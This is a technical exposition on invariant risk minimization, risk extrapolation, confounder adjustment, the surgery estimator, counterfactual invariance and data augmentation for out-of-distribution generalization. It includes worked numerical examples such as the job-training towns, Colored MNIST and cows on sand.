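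Yet P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.60 in both towns. IRM cannot learn this number, because 0.60 is not the best prediction in either town for people who enrolled. IRM looks for invariance among conditional distributions of the observed data, so it finds an interventional distribution only if that distribution equals one of these conditionals, as it does when the features include all of Y's parents.

Lopez-Paz compares the search for an invariant representation to the search for a valid adjustment set. In both cases we look for a function of the covariates that gives a conditional independence. IRM needs the outcome to be independent of the environment given that function, while adjustment needs conditional ignorability.

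### From the objective to IRMv1

The bilevel problem is hard to solve for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues derive a penalty that ordinary training can handle. They begin by replacing the constraint with an extra term:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e) ]

where D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e, and λ sets how much this counts relative to the error.

Suppose that w is linear and the loss is the squared error. The best classifier in an environment then satisfies the normal equations of linear regression,

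E[ΦΦᵀ] w = E[ΦY]

where Φ is short for the vector of features Φ(X). We could solve these equations and let D be the squared distance between w and the solution, but this behaves badly. In the example, take the features X₁ and cX₂ with the classifier (1, 0), which ignores the second feature. When σ² = 10, the best classifier is (0.09, 0.91/c). As c approaches zero, its second coefficient grows without limit, and so does the distance. At c = 0, where X₂ has disappeared from the representation, the distance suddenly drops to zero. A training algorithm that follows the slope of this penalty would move away from the correct answer.

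Arjovsky and colleagues therefore measure by how much w violates the equations:

D = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ] w − E[ΦY]‖²

In the example this is c²σ⁴, which is 100c² in the first environment and 400c² in the second. Both decrease smoothly to zero as c approaches zero.

This version has a loophole. If we multiply the features by 0.01 and the classifier by 100, the predictions stay the same, but D becomes 10,000 times smaller. We can prevent this by fixing w and training only Φ. Any nonzero w will do, because Φ can adjust to compensate.

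The fixed classifier can even be a single number. For linear models and convex losses, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a predictor v satisfies the constraint for some representation exactly when

v · ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0

in every environment, where ∇Rᵉ(v) is the gradient of the risk. This means that multiplying all the predictions by a constant would not reduce the error anywhere. So Φ can output the prediction itself, w can be the number 1.0, and we only need to check whether some other multiplier would be better.

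For the squared error, the derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1.0, is

2 (E[Φ²] − E[ΦY])

which is twice the violation of the normal equation. Other losses have such a derivative too, and this leads to the practical objective, IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ

where the gradient is with respect to w at w = 1.0. During training, the gradient comes from a random batch of examples. Squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a value on average, so the algorithm multiplies the gradients from two separate batches.

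We can solve the example by hand. For the predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the penalty in an environment is zero if

σ² (a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

With a single environment, the solutions form an ellipse. But if the equation holds for two different values of σ², both the bracket and b² must be zero. Then b = 0 and a² = a, so a is either 0 or 1. The only invariant predictors are the one that always returns zero and the one that returns X₁. The second has the smaller error, so IRM selects it.

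With more features, each environment confines the predictor to an ellipsoid, and the solutions lie where all the ellipsoids meet. These solutions always include the zero predictor and usually form several separate pieces, so the result of training can depend on its starting point.

### How many environments a linear model needs

IRM can check invariance only in the training environments, but it is useful only if the invariance also holds in new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does for linear models if the training environments are numerous and varied enough.

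They assume that in every environment

Y = γ · Z₁ + ε

where Z₁ is a set of stable features and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. Other features, Z₂, may be related to Z₁ and to the noise in any way, and these relations may change. For example, Z₁ might contain the causes of Y and Z₂ its effects, although the theorem does not require a causal graph. The investigator observes d inputs, which are linear mixtures of Z₁ and Z₂, and the mixing must leave enough information to reconstruct Z₁.

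Let Φ be a linear representation of rank r, which means that it keeps r dimensions of the inputs and discards d − r. The theorem states that if Φ and w satisfy the normal equations in at least

d − r + d/r

training environments, and these environments are in "linear general position", then the predictor is invariant in every environment.

The proof is by contradiction. Write v for the learned predictor and v* for the correct one, and suppose that they differ. For each environment, define the vector

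qₑ = E[XXᵀ](v − v*) − E[Xε]

The normal equations then become Φqₑ = 0, so every qₑ lies in the d − r dimensions that Φ discards. But linear general position means that, for any incorrect v, the qₑ together span more than d − r dimensions. This is a contradiction, so v = v*.

The required number comes from counting dimensions. The vectors from m environments form a table with m rows and d columns. Confining them to d − r dimensions imposes r(m − d + r) conditions on the table, and a wrong predictor has only d coefficients with which to meet them. If the conditions outnumber the coefficients, then for almost all collections of environments no wrong predictor can meet them. Rearranging gives

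m > d − r + d/r

(The definition of linear general position has this strict inequality, although the theorem says "at least".)

Suppose there are 20 inputs and the representation keeps 10 dimensions. The formula gives 20 − 10 + 20/10 = 12, so we need 12 environments, or 13 with the strict inequality. A representation that kept one dimension would need 39 or 40. With 1,000 inputs and 100 dimensions, the formula gives 910. Few data sets come from so many distinct conditions. Extra environments help only if they differ in new ways, so two random halves of one data set count as one environment.

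The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In the example with one cause and one effect, the formula requires at least three environments, but two were enough. Arjovsky and colleagues also simulated systems with ten causes and ten effects of Y, using only three environments. In some versions they hid the individual variables behind a random rotation or added a hidden confounder, which breaks the theorem's assumption about the noise. They report that IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions.

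In other systems, a large number of environments is unavoidable. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves for a linear classification model that if there are no more environments than spurious features, the best IRM solution uses some of those features.

### What is unproved for nonlinear models

Part of the argument carries over to neural networks. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* considers any representation, linear or not, for which the distribution of Y given the features changes by at most δ (in total variation distance) between any two environments, including future ones. If the expected training loss is at most η for every value of the features and no single loss exceeds C, then the expected loss in any new environment is at most

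η + Cδ

Nobody can check the condition on δ, because it concerns environments without data. For linear models, the theorem addresses this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each further environment also removes one degree of freedom from the possible nonlinear representations, but they could not find a suitable definition of general position or prove that it usually holds. They left this for future work and suggested that two environments may often be enough.

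IRMv1 has a further weakness when the representation is nonlinear. Its penalty only measures whether multiplying the predictions by a constant would reduce the error, while the original constraint compares w with every possible classifier. A predictor that always returns zero therefore has no penalty, even if the mean of Y is 5 in one environment and 10 in another, although the error term would rule it out in this case. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether other predictors that are not invariant could do well on both terms, and a later section describes some that do.

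The model must also be flexible enough to express the true relation. Suppose Y = X², where X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that depends on the environment. X is the only cause of Y and determines it completely, but the only invariant predictor proportional to X is the one that always returns zero. For models this simple, Arjovsky and colleagues recommend reducing λ and falling back on ERM.

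### Colored MNIST

The 2019 paper tested IRM on Colored MNIST, an artificial task made from a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Each image gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flipping this label with probability 0.25 gives the final label. The colour matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0) unless it is flipped, which happens with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. The correlation between colour and label is therefore reversed in the test environment.

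The graph is shape → label → colour, with an arrow from E into colour, so it has the same form as X₁ → Y → X₂. If each label is equally common, the design implies these probabilities that the label is 1:

| What we know about the image | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit from 5 to 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Red | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Digit from 5 to 9, and red | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

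Shape d-separates the label from E, so the first row is constant. The other rows vary because they condition on colour, which is an effect of the label, and the way the label determines colour changes with E. Recolouring an image does not change its label, so p(y|do(colour)) = p(y).

The 25% label noise is important because without it shape would predict the label perfectly, and ERM could succeed with enough data. With the noise, shape is right 75% of the time and colour 85% on average across the training environments. The most accurate classifier for the training data follows colour regardless of shape, and would be right only 10% of the time in the test environment.

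| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

ERM behaved much as the graph predicts. Its training accuracy was slightly above the 85% that colour alone would give, probably because the network also memorised some of the training images. IRM was less accurate than ERM in training but about 50 percentage points more accurate in the test environment. It did slightly worse than the network trained only on greyscale images, which could not use colour. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the IRM network was not perfectly invariant, especially where its predictions were most extreme, and attributed this to the small number of examples there.

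This experiment shows that the penalty can stop a network from relying on a misleading feature, even with only two training environments and no theorem that covers the case. But the task suits the method unusually well, because the invariant relation is exact and the strength of the spurious correlation differs between the training environments. If the colour had flipped with probability 0.1 in both, every row of the table would be the same in both environments, and IRM would not favour shape over colour. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, calls this variation between training environments crucial to the method's success.

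The comparison also depends on how the researchers chose λ and the other settings. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) repeats the Colored MNIST results and marks some of them as tuned on the test set. In a real application, nobody would have test data with the correlation reversed. Lopez-Paz now describes the evidence that IRM improves on ERM as limited, and a later section compares the two on real data.

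It is also debatable how often real images have a graph like this one. Schölkopf regards recognising handwritten digits as an anticausal problem, because the writer's intention produces the pixels. The 2019 paper ends with a dialogue between two students, one of whom disagrees. This student argues that people usually create the labels by looking at the images, so the image causes the label and p(y|x) should be stable. ERM would then have a good chance of working on its own. The other student expects invariance to matter more when the label comes from something other than the image, such as a biopsy when a network examines an X-ray.

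### Risk extrapolation

The closest variant of IRM, risk extrapolation (REx), looks for predictors whose average error is the same in every environment. Its simpler version, V-REx, minimises

Σₑ Rᵉ + β Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

where β sets the weight on the variance of the m training errors. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that follows colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while one that follows shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. A large β therefore favours shape, although both training errors rise. V-REx reached 68.7% in the test environment, about the same as IRM. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves that in a linear structural model, equal errors are enough to identify the causal coefficients if the environments include three different settings of each feature and none changes the mechanism for Y.

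That last condition matters because equal errors and equal conditional means are different requirements. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls a predictor with equal errors an invariant-risk predictor, which need not satisfy IRM's constraint. In the example with one cause and one effect, the regression on X₁ has errors of 10 and 20 because Y is noisier in the second environment. ERM's errors are 0.92 and 0.96, so V-REx would select the predictor that relies on X₂. REx does better than IRM when the environments also differ in how common each kind of input is. On three variants of Colored MNIST with such differences, V-REx clearly outperformed IRM.

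## Can a classifier adjust for a confounder directly?

Given enrolment alone, IRM could not learn the interventional probability of 0.60 in the job-training example. A classifier can produce this number if its training data also record education. We fit a model of p(y|x,c) and then predict, for a new case with features x,

Σ p(y|x,c) p(c)

where p(c) is the share of each value of C in the training data. The new case needs no record of C, because the prediction averages over its values. Landeiro and Culotta built a text classifier on this formula in 2016, adjusting for a confounder that they had measured.

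Adjustment makes predictions worse in the population the training data came from. Suppose we train on data from Town 1 and then predict, for each of the four towns, the employment rate among people who enrolled.

| Town | Actual rate | Error of the ordinary prediction (0.72) | Error of the adjusted prediction (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
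| 4 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Towns 1 to 3 differ only in how they recruit, and across them adjustment halves the largest error. The adjusted prediction would be exactly right in a town where enrolment was independent of education, because p(c|x) equals p(c) there. In Town 4, where more residents have a high level of education, the adjusted prediction has three times the error of the ordinary one. Adjustment therefore helps if the link between the features and the confounder weakens or reverses while the confounder stays about as common.

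### Dictionaries of contexts

Vision researchers seldom have a record of each photograph's context, so some build a dictionary of contexts, for instance by averaging the features of similar training images, and treat its entries as the values of C. Running the classifier once per entry would be slow, so they average over the entries inside the network, before it turns scores into probabilities.

Averaging the scores before converting them to probabilities only approximates the average of the probabilities. Suppose an image gets a score of 4 with one context and 0 with another, and both contexts are equally common. The logistic function turns these scores into probabilities of 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74. Averaging the scores first gives 2, which the function turns into a probability of 0.88.

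The approximation can also remove the adjustment entirely. If the score is a sum g(x) + h(c), averaging over the dictionary leaves g(x) plus a constant that doesn't depend on the image. The constant makes one class more likely for every image, but g(x) can rely on the background as much as before. If each entry's weight also depends on the image, the added term varies between images, but the weights are no longer p(c).

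### From the adjustment formula to an invariance penalty

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance and Invariance Inductive Bias for Learning from Insufficient Data*, start from the adjustment formula and end with a variant of IRM. They want to train image classifiers on few images, without using a pretrained network. In their main example, every swan in the training data is white, while the dogs come in several colours. A network can then recognise swans by their whiteness and may mistake a black swan for a dog.

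C here stands for everything in an image that has nothing to do with its class, such as colour or background. Wang and colleagues would like to minimise the average loss when the labels come from p(y|do(x)):

R = Σ L(f(x), y) p(y|x,c) p(c) p(x)

where L is the loss and the sum runs over x, y and c. Their appendix derives this from rules 2 and 3, as we did earlier. It refers to "our causal graph", but the paper never draws one. The derivation works if C satisfies the back-door criterion, which suggests the job-training graph again, with C → X, C → Y and X → Y.

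They argue that with enough data, images of every kind appear in every context, so p(c|x) is close to p(c) and R is close to the ordinary training error. With little data, the most common context dominates. As evidence, they report that accuracy on photographs of hens fell from 86.0% to 4.0% as they shrank the training set. But a large network trained from scratch on a handful of images would do badly even if context and class were unrelated. A bigger sample from the same source would contain the same proportion of white swans, so their argument requires more varied data, not just more data.

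Nobody can compute R directly, because the training data don't record C. Even if they did, inverse weighting would fail, since no weight can make up for missing black swans. Wang and colleagues turn to IRM for this reason. Suppose one environment contains white swans and white dogs, and another contains white swans and black dogs. Whiteness is useless for telling the animals apart in the first and perfect in the second, while shape works equally well in both. A penalty on features whose relation to the label changes between environments should therefore remove whiteness, even though only the dogs vary in color and neither environment contains a black swan.

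Their method, EqInv, has three steps:

1. Train a network without labels so that different images get different features and altered copies of one image get similar features. This discourages the network from reducing every swan to "white".
2. Construct two environments for each class. Both contain all the images of that class. One also contains the half of the other images that most resemble the class, and the other contains the rest.
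3. Learn which features to keep, using a penalty on differences between the environments.

Resemblance in step 2 depends on the animal as well as the background, so EqInv first subtracts the average resemblance between each pair of classes. For step 3, the paper describes the IRM penalty but uses the variance penalty from V-REx. The interventional distribution motivates EqInv but plays no part in the computation, which never estimates p(y|x,c) or sums over c.

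With ten training images for each of 1,000 classes, EqInv reached 25.2% test accuracy, compared with 17.0% for one widely used form of pretraining. On NICO, a collection of animal photographs whose contexts differ between training and test, it raised the best result from 60.3% to 64.1%. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from step 1, the pretraining. With twenty images per class, pretraining alone raised accuracy from 12.4% to 34.9%, and the other two steps added about three percentage points.

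EqInv also helped on a data set with about a thousand images per class, where context should matter less. Wang and colleagues attribute that gain to the additional supervised loss in step 3. The same loss may explain part of the gain on the small data sets, so these results do not isolate the benefit of invariance.

### Images that show their context

More varied data could include the missing black swans. But positivity also fails when each image shows its own context, and no data could fix that. Puli and colleagues call such a context a functional confounder. If x is a photograph of a cow on grass and c is sand, p(y|x,c) conditions on something that cannot happen, yet the adjustment formula requires a value for it.

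A network with a dictionary of contexts still returns a number, because it can combine the features of any image with any entry. But the number is an extrapolation that depends on how the designers chose to combine features and entries, and no photograph could show it to be wrong.

EqInv avoids the undefined terms by comparing groups of images instead of one image in several contexts. But it has to assume that the same shape indicates a swan whether the bird is black or white, which its training data cannot confirm.

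We could also apply the formula to part of the image, such as the animal's shape S. Cow-shaped animals occur on both grass and sand, so p(y|s,c) is defined for both backgrounds. But we would first have to separate the shape from the background, and a classifier that could do that would have little need to adjust.

### Labels that cause the image

Another objection is that the label may cause the image, in which case p(y|do(x)) is just the base rate p(y), as we saw for anticausal prediction. In the appendix where they derive their formula, Wang and colleagues also describe images as products of their attributes, and give the example of someone who thinks of a "0" and writes it down. On that account, the digit causes the image, so the derivation does not apply.

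If annotators base their labels on the images, as the student in the 2019 dialogue replies, the context can influence the label only through the image, unless the annotators know something about the context that the image does not show. Without such knowledge, there is no open back-door path, so p(y|do(x)) = p(y|x) and there is nothing to adjust for. Adjustment is useful only if the context also affects the label by a path that bypasses the image.

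Text offers more plausible cases, such as an example in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), where a model predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will mark it as helpful. The text influences the readers, so X → Y. If books get more positive reviews than other products, and people who buy books are also more likely to mark a review as helpful, the product type is a confounder. But the product type may still be obvious from the text, in which case positivity fails again.

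A small example shows which intervention would be useful for images. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, that 90% of cows and 10% of camels stand on grass, and that the animal's apparent shape matches the label with probability 0.8, independently of the background. We see what looks like a cow standing on sand.

| Calculation | Probability that it is a cow |
|---|---|
| Observe shape and background | 0.31 |
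| Set shape and background | 0.50 |
| Observe shape, set background | 0.80 |
| Apply the adjustment formula to shape, with the background as C | 0.64 |

Setting both shape and background gives the base rate, as the objection predicts. The adjustment formula gives 0.64, but this is not the effect of any intervention, because the graph has no arrow from shape to label. The useful calculation is to set the background and only observe the shape, which gives 0.80. This would be correct wherever the background is independent of the animal.

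### The surgery estimator

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) turned this kind of calculation into a general method in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*. Their surgery estimator sets the features whose mechanisms may change and conditions on the others.

In their example, a hospital wants to diagnose lung cancer (Y) from chest pain (W) and aspirin use (A). Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which is unrecorded, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. How readily they prescribe it to smokers varies by hospital, so E has an arrow into A. Conditioning on A opens the path E → A ← smoking → Y, and so does conditioning on W, because W is a descendant of A. The distribution of Y given A, W or both is therefore not invariant, and a method that searches for invariant subsets of features can only predict the base rate.

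Setting A removes the arrows from E and from smoking. This leaves

p(y|w,do(a)) ∝ p(y) p(w|y,a)

in which neither factor depends on the prescription policy. To see the effect, suppose that 10% of patients have cancer. Among patients who take aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 5% of the others have chest pain. For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, the surgery estimator gives

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.47

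at every hospital. The ordinary conditional probability replaces the 10% with the share of aspirin users who have cancer. If that share is 20% at one hospital and 5% at another, the probability is 0.67 at one and 0.30 at the other.

The user must supply a causal graph, including hidden common causes, and mark the mechanisms that may change. The algorithm then checks, for every subset of the remaining features, whether observational data determine the distribution of Y given that subset under an intervention that sets the unstable features. From the distributions that pass, it picks the one with the lowest error on held-out training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the chosen predictor is stable and that the algorithm finds a stable predictor of this kind whenever one exists. Every invariant conditional distribution is a special case of these interventional distributions, so the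 method succeeds whenever a search for invariant subsets would.

It can even handle a change in the mechanism of the label, which leaves no invariant subset. In the hospital example, it would then use p(w|y,a) alone, which treats cancer and its absence as equally likely beforehand. The result is stable, but it is the correct probability only where half of the patients have cancer.

In simulations of the hospital example with numerical variables, the surgery estimator's error stayed the same however much the prescription policy differed from those in the training hospitals. Ordinary regression had a lower error than the surgery estimator when the policy was close to the training policies, but a much higher one when it was far from them.

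The evidence from real data is mixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, holding out one season at a time in each of two years. They guessed the graph and assumed that the mechanisms for temperature, humidity and wind change with the seasons. The surgery estimator had the lowest error in three of the eight tests. Anchor regression, a method that protects against shifts of limited size, was best or tied for best in the other five. In one of those, the surgery estimator's squared error was 54.8, against 47.7 for ordinary regression. Either the guessed graph was wrong or the seasons differed too little for the gain in stability to outweigh the loss in accuracy.

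### Reweighting the training data

The surgery estimator needs named variables and a graph, so we can't apply it to raw pixels. If the training images come with a label for the background, we can get a similar result by reweighting them. Each image with label y and background c counts

p(y) p(c) / p(y,c)

times. Suppose we have 45 cows on grass, 5 cows on sand, 5 camels on grass and 45 camels on sand. The images in the two large groups each count 0.56 times and those in the two small groups 5 times, so every group has a total weight of 25. The background no longer predicts the label. In the example of the apparent cow on sand, a classifier trained on the weighted images would give 0.80. Makar and colleagues and Puli and colleagues have both used reweighting to break the link between label and nuisance (a feature that should not affect the prediction).

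This is inverse weighting with the label in place of the treatment. It therefore requires each label to occur with each background, which is much easier to satisfy than requiring each image to occur in each context. A few images of cows on sand are enough in principle, but five such images would carry half the total weight of the cow images, and their peculiarities would influence the classifier in proportion. If there are no cows on sand, reweighting fails, as Wang and colleagues say.

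### Which independence to enforce

Instead of changing the weights, we can penalise a classifier whose predictions depend on the nuisance. Veitch and colleagues show that the right penalty depends on the causal direction. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if changing C, and whatever parts of the input C influences, never changes its prediction:

f(X(c)) = f(X(c′)) for all values c and c′

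where X(c) is the input we would have seen if somebody had set C to c. We never see the same review written with two different sentiments, so we cannot check this directly. But it implies an independence that we can check in ordinary data.

| How the data arise | Example | Implied independence |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Predicting a film's star rating from a review, with genre as C | f(X) and C are independent given Y |
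| The text causes the label; C and Y have a common cause | Predicting helpfulness votes, with sentiment as C | f(X) and C are independent |
| The text causes the label; C and Y affect which cases enter the sample | The same, keeping only some of the reviews | f(X) and C are independent given Y |

We can derive these from d-separation. Let X₀ be the part of the text that C does not influence, which is all that an invariant predictor can use. If the label causes the text, any association between X₀ and C runs through Y, as in X₀ ← Y ← H → C, and conditioning on Y blocks it. If the text causes the label, the path is X₀ → Y ← H → C. Y is now a collider, so X₀ and C are independent until we condition on it. With selection the path is X₀ → Y → S ← C, where the sample conditions on S, and conditioning on Y blocks the path again. (This last case also assumes that the parts of the text that C influences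 tell us nothing more about Y once we know C and X₀.)

The wrong penalty can make a classifier worse. In the cow example, a classifier that uses only the animal's shape is right 80% of the time on either background, so its predictions are independent of the background given the label. But it labels 74% of the photographs on grass and 26% of those on sand as cows, because most cows stand on grass. Penalizing the difference between these shares would push the classifier away from the correct rule.

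Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, a language model that they trained further on Amazon reviews. They predicted whether a product belonged to the category "Clothing", a label that influenced the text, and helpfulness votes, a label that the text influenced. Sentiment was the nuisance in both tasks, and they changed it by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. In the clothing task, the mismatched penalty made them more sensitive.

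The matching penalty also helped when the correlation between label and sentiment changed. The two agreed in 30% of cases in the training data. On data where they agreed in 80% of cases, the ordinary classifier of helpfulness did worse than chance, while classifiers with the matching penalty were much more accurate. Under the training conditions, the classifiers with the penalty were slightly less accurate, as expected, because they give up a correlation that is useful there.

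This approach needs only one environment, whereas IRM needs several, but someone has to identify the nuisance and record it, at least approximately. The researchers also prove that if only the non-causal association between C and Y changes in a new environment, and each label stays as common as it was in training, the invariant predictor with the lowest training error also has the lowest error of any invariant predictor in the new environment. When the text causes the label, the proof requires further assumptions, such as that the confounder's effect adds to the text's.

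A predictor that is not invariant may do better than an invariant one in every environment. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful, but a predictor that is counterfactually invariant to sentiment cannot use that detail.

### Weaker definitions and newer penalties

A classifier can satisfy the right independence without being counterfactually invariant. Suppose changing the background would turn half of a classifier's "cow" answers into "camel" and just as many "camel" answers into "cow". The overall distribution of answers would stay the same, even though many individual answers would change.

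Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, define invariance by distributions. Among cases with the same observed characteristics, predictions must have the same distribution whatever value someone sets C to. They give graphical conditions under which an independence in observational data is sufficient for this property. Veitch and colleagues use a stronger property, and the independence they derive is necessary for it but not sufficient.

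Veitch and colleagues measure dependence by comparing the distribution of predictions between values of C, separately for each label if necessary. With many labels or nuisances, each comparison has few examples, and a continuous label does not divide the data into groups. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) proposes a penalty for these cases. In its causal graph, the label causes the image, and the nuisances may be unwanted mediators between the two or variables associated with the label for some other reason. The paper proves that if the predictions are independent of all the nuisances given the label, the label influences the predictions only through its direct effect on the image.

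Their penalty is the conditional distance correlation. Among cases with similar labels, it measures whether pairs with very different predictions also tend to have very different nuisances. It lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 only if the predictions and the nuisances are independent given the label.

Kavak and colleagues compared DISCO with two earlier penalties, one of them from Quinzan and colleagues, on three regression tasks. DISCO did about as well as both at predicting the pose of a face under varying light and the height of a shape in a simple image. It did slightly better at predicting the rotation of simulated three-dimensional objects whose position, size and brightness were nuisance variables. DISCO has one kernel setting to tune where the others have three, but doubling the number of images in a training batch multiplies DISCO's computation by eight and theirs by four.

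### Data augmentation as an intervention

All these penalties require a record of the nuisance. Data augmentation, which trains a model on randomly altered copies of its inputs, requires only a way to change it. Researchers usually augment data to prevent overfitting. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, show that it can also reduce confounding. They assume that

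Y = f(X) + noise

where a hidden confounder may influence both X and the noise, and that the alteration g leaves the outcome unchanged, so f(gx) = f(x). The altered inputs and the original outcomes then have exactly the distribution we would get if somebody had intervened on X, passing its usual value through g before it could affect Y. It is a mild intervention, because X keeps whatever dependence on the confounder the alteration does not disturb.

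For example, let

X₁ = H + U₁, X₂ = H + U₂, Y = X₁ + H + V

where H is hidden and all the variables on the right, apart from X₁, are independent with variance one. X₂ has no effect on Y, so we may add as much random noise to it as we like. Ordinary regression gives coefficients of 1.33 for X₁ and 0.33 for X₂, when the true effects are 1 and 0. With a great deal of noise in X₂, they become 1.5 and 0.

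The spurious coefficient disappears, but the other moves further from the true effect because X₂ no longer helps to account for H. Suppose we set both features to values drawn from their usual joint distribution, independently of H. Confounding then adds 0.67 to the squared error of the ordinary regression and 0.50 to that of the augmented one. Akbar and colleagues prove that in linear Gaussian models with unlimited data, augmentation never increases this excess error, and reduces it only if it disturbs features that are correlated with the confounded part of the outcome. An individual coefficient can still move further from the true effect, as one does here.

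They also propose a stronger version that treats the random alterations much like an instrumental variable, in effect training against the worst alterations within a certain range. They tested both versions on 12 data sets from an optical device, in which a light sensor measured a small image on a screen while a hidden variable controlled lights that affected both the camera and the sensor. Adding random noise to the images brought the estimates closer to the true effect than ordinary training did, and the stronger version did better still.

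Akbar and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of X on Y is trivial if the label causes the features, and note that much earlier causal work on augmentation assumed that direction. Their own theory concerns features that affect the outcome, and it relies on knowing which alterations leave the outcome unchanged. In Colored MNIST, for instance, we could recolour the digits at random only because we already know that colour does not determine the label, and given that knowledge we could simply convert the images to greyscale.

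## Can data show whether the equality holds or what to adjust for?

All of these classifiers rely on knowledge from outside the data, such as a causal graph, a record of the confounder or an alteration known to be harmless. In chapter 6 of *Causality* (2000; second edition 2009), Pearl argues that no statistical test on a single observational data set can show that confounding is absent.

Confounding is absent if p(y|do(x)) = p(y|x), but one data set does not determine p(y|do(x)). In the earlier table, X → Y and X ← H → Y produced the same data, although only the second contains a confounder. Any test of those data has the same chance of reporting confounding in both cases, so it can't be reliable in both.

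Pearl also examines a traditional criterion from epidemiology, which uses only associations. Under this criterion, X and Y are unconfounded if every variable Z that X does not influence is either independent of X or independent of Y given X. We can't check this for unmeasured variables, and the criterion can be wrong even for measured ones. Suppose that X = 1 if two coins match and Y = 1 if they differ. Neither coin on its own is associated with X or Y, so both meet the criterion, yet Y is always the opposite of X although X has no effect on it. The M-shaped graph leads to the opposite error, because C is associated with both X and Y, but p(y|do(x)) = p(y|x) without any adjustment.

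### Stable and incidental equality

Pearl calls the equality of p(y|do(x)) and p(y|x) stable if it holds in every model that satisfies the investigator's assumptions, and incidental if it depends on the particular parameter values of one model. If the assumptions are a causal graph, the equality is stable exactly when no back-door path is open.

For an incidental equality, consider

X = C₁ + C₂ + U, Y = bX + C₁ − C₂ + V

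where C₁, C₂, U and V are independent and Gaussian. C₁ and C₂ both confound the effect of X. If we regress Y on X alone, the slope is

b + [var(C₁) − var(C₂)] / [var(C₁) + var(C₂) + var(U)]

and the second term is the confounding bias.

| Variances | Confounding bias |
|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 0 |
| var(C₁) = 2, others 1 | 0.25 |
| var(C₂) = 2, others 1 | −0.25 |
| var(U) = 2, others 1 | 0 |

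In the first row, the biases from the two confounders cancel exactly. Because the variables are Gaussian, the whole distribution p(y|x) then equals p(y|do(x)), not just its mean. Adjusting for C₁ alone would change the bias from 0 to −0.5, since nothing would offset the bias from C₂.

Pearl offers a one-sided test. Suppose X does not influence Z, but Z may influence Y. If Z is associated with X, and with Y given X, the equality is not stable, so it either fails or holds by coincidence. C₁ meets both conditions here. But failing to find such a variable does not prove that none exists.

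An incidental equality may not hold in a different environment. If C₁ has twice the variance in a second town, the slope there is higher by 0.25. No amount of data from the first town could have shown this. Comparing the slopes is not enough to tell how the towns differ, because the slope would also change if b differed and would stay the same if only var(U) did. Data from several environments therefore provide information that data from one cannot, but using it requires an assumption about how the environments differ.

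### Comparing estimates across environments

The simplest such assumption is that p(y|do(x),c) is the same in every environment. If C also satisfies the back-door criterion, then p(y|x,c) equals p(y|do(x),c) and must also be the same in every environment. If p(y|x,c) differs between environments, at least one of the two assumptions is false. In Towns 1 to 3, for example, an investigator with no record of education would see the employment rate among enrolled people fall from 0.72 to 0.48. If the investigator knew that the programme worked equally well in all three towns, they could infer from this fall that there was confounding.

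One of the environments can be a randomised trial, which estimates p(y|do(x)) directly. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) reviews tests that compare observational estimates with a trial or with one another. These tests all assume that effects carry over between the populations, at least among people with the same covariates.

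The four towns show why the covariates matter. Suppose that the observational data come from Town 1 and the trial takes place in Town 4, where more people are highly educated. The trial gives an employment rate of 0.72 if everyone enrolled, which is also the unadjusted rate in Town 1. A direct comparison would therefore make the confounded estimate look right and the adjusted estimate of 0.60 look wrong, even though 0.60 is correct for Town 1. If we compare people with the same education, both sources give 0.8 for high education and 0.4 for low. We would still have to assume that the towns don't differ in some unrecorded way that alters the effect, such as the quality of the instructors. A small trial could also miss a moderate bias.

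### Independent mechanisms

Effects often differ between places. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) allows for this by assuming instead that the mechanisms vary independently of one another, so that knowing how a town recruits people does not help us guess how its employers behave. The paper's test takes two people from the same environment and checks whether one person's treatment helps predict the other's outcome.

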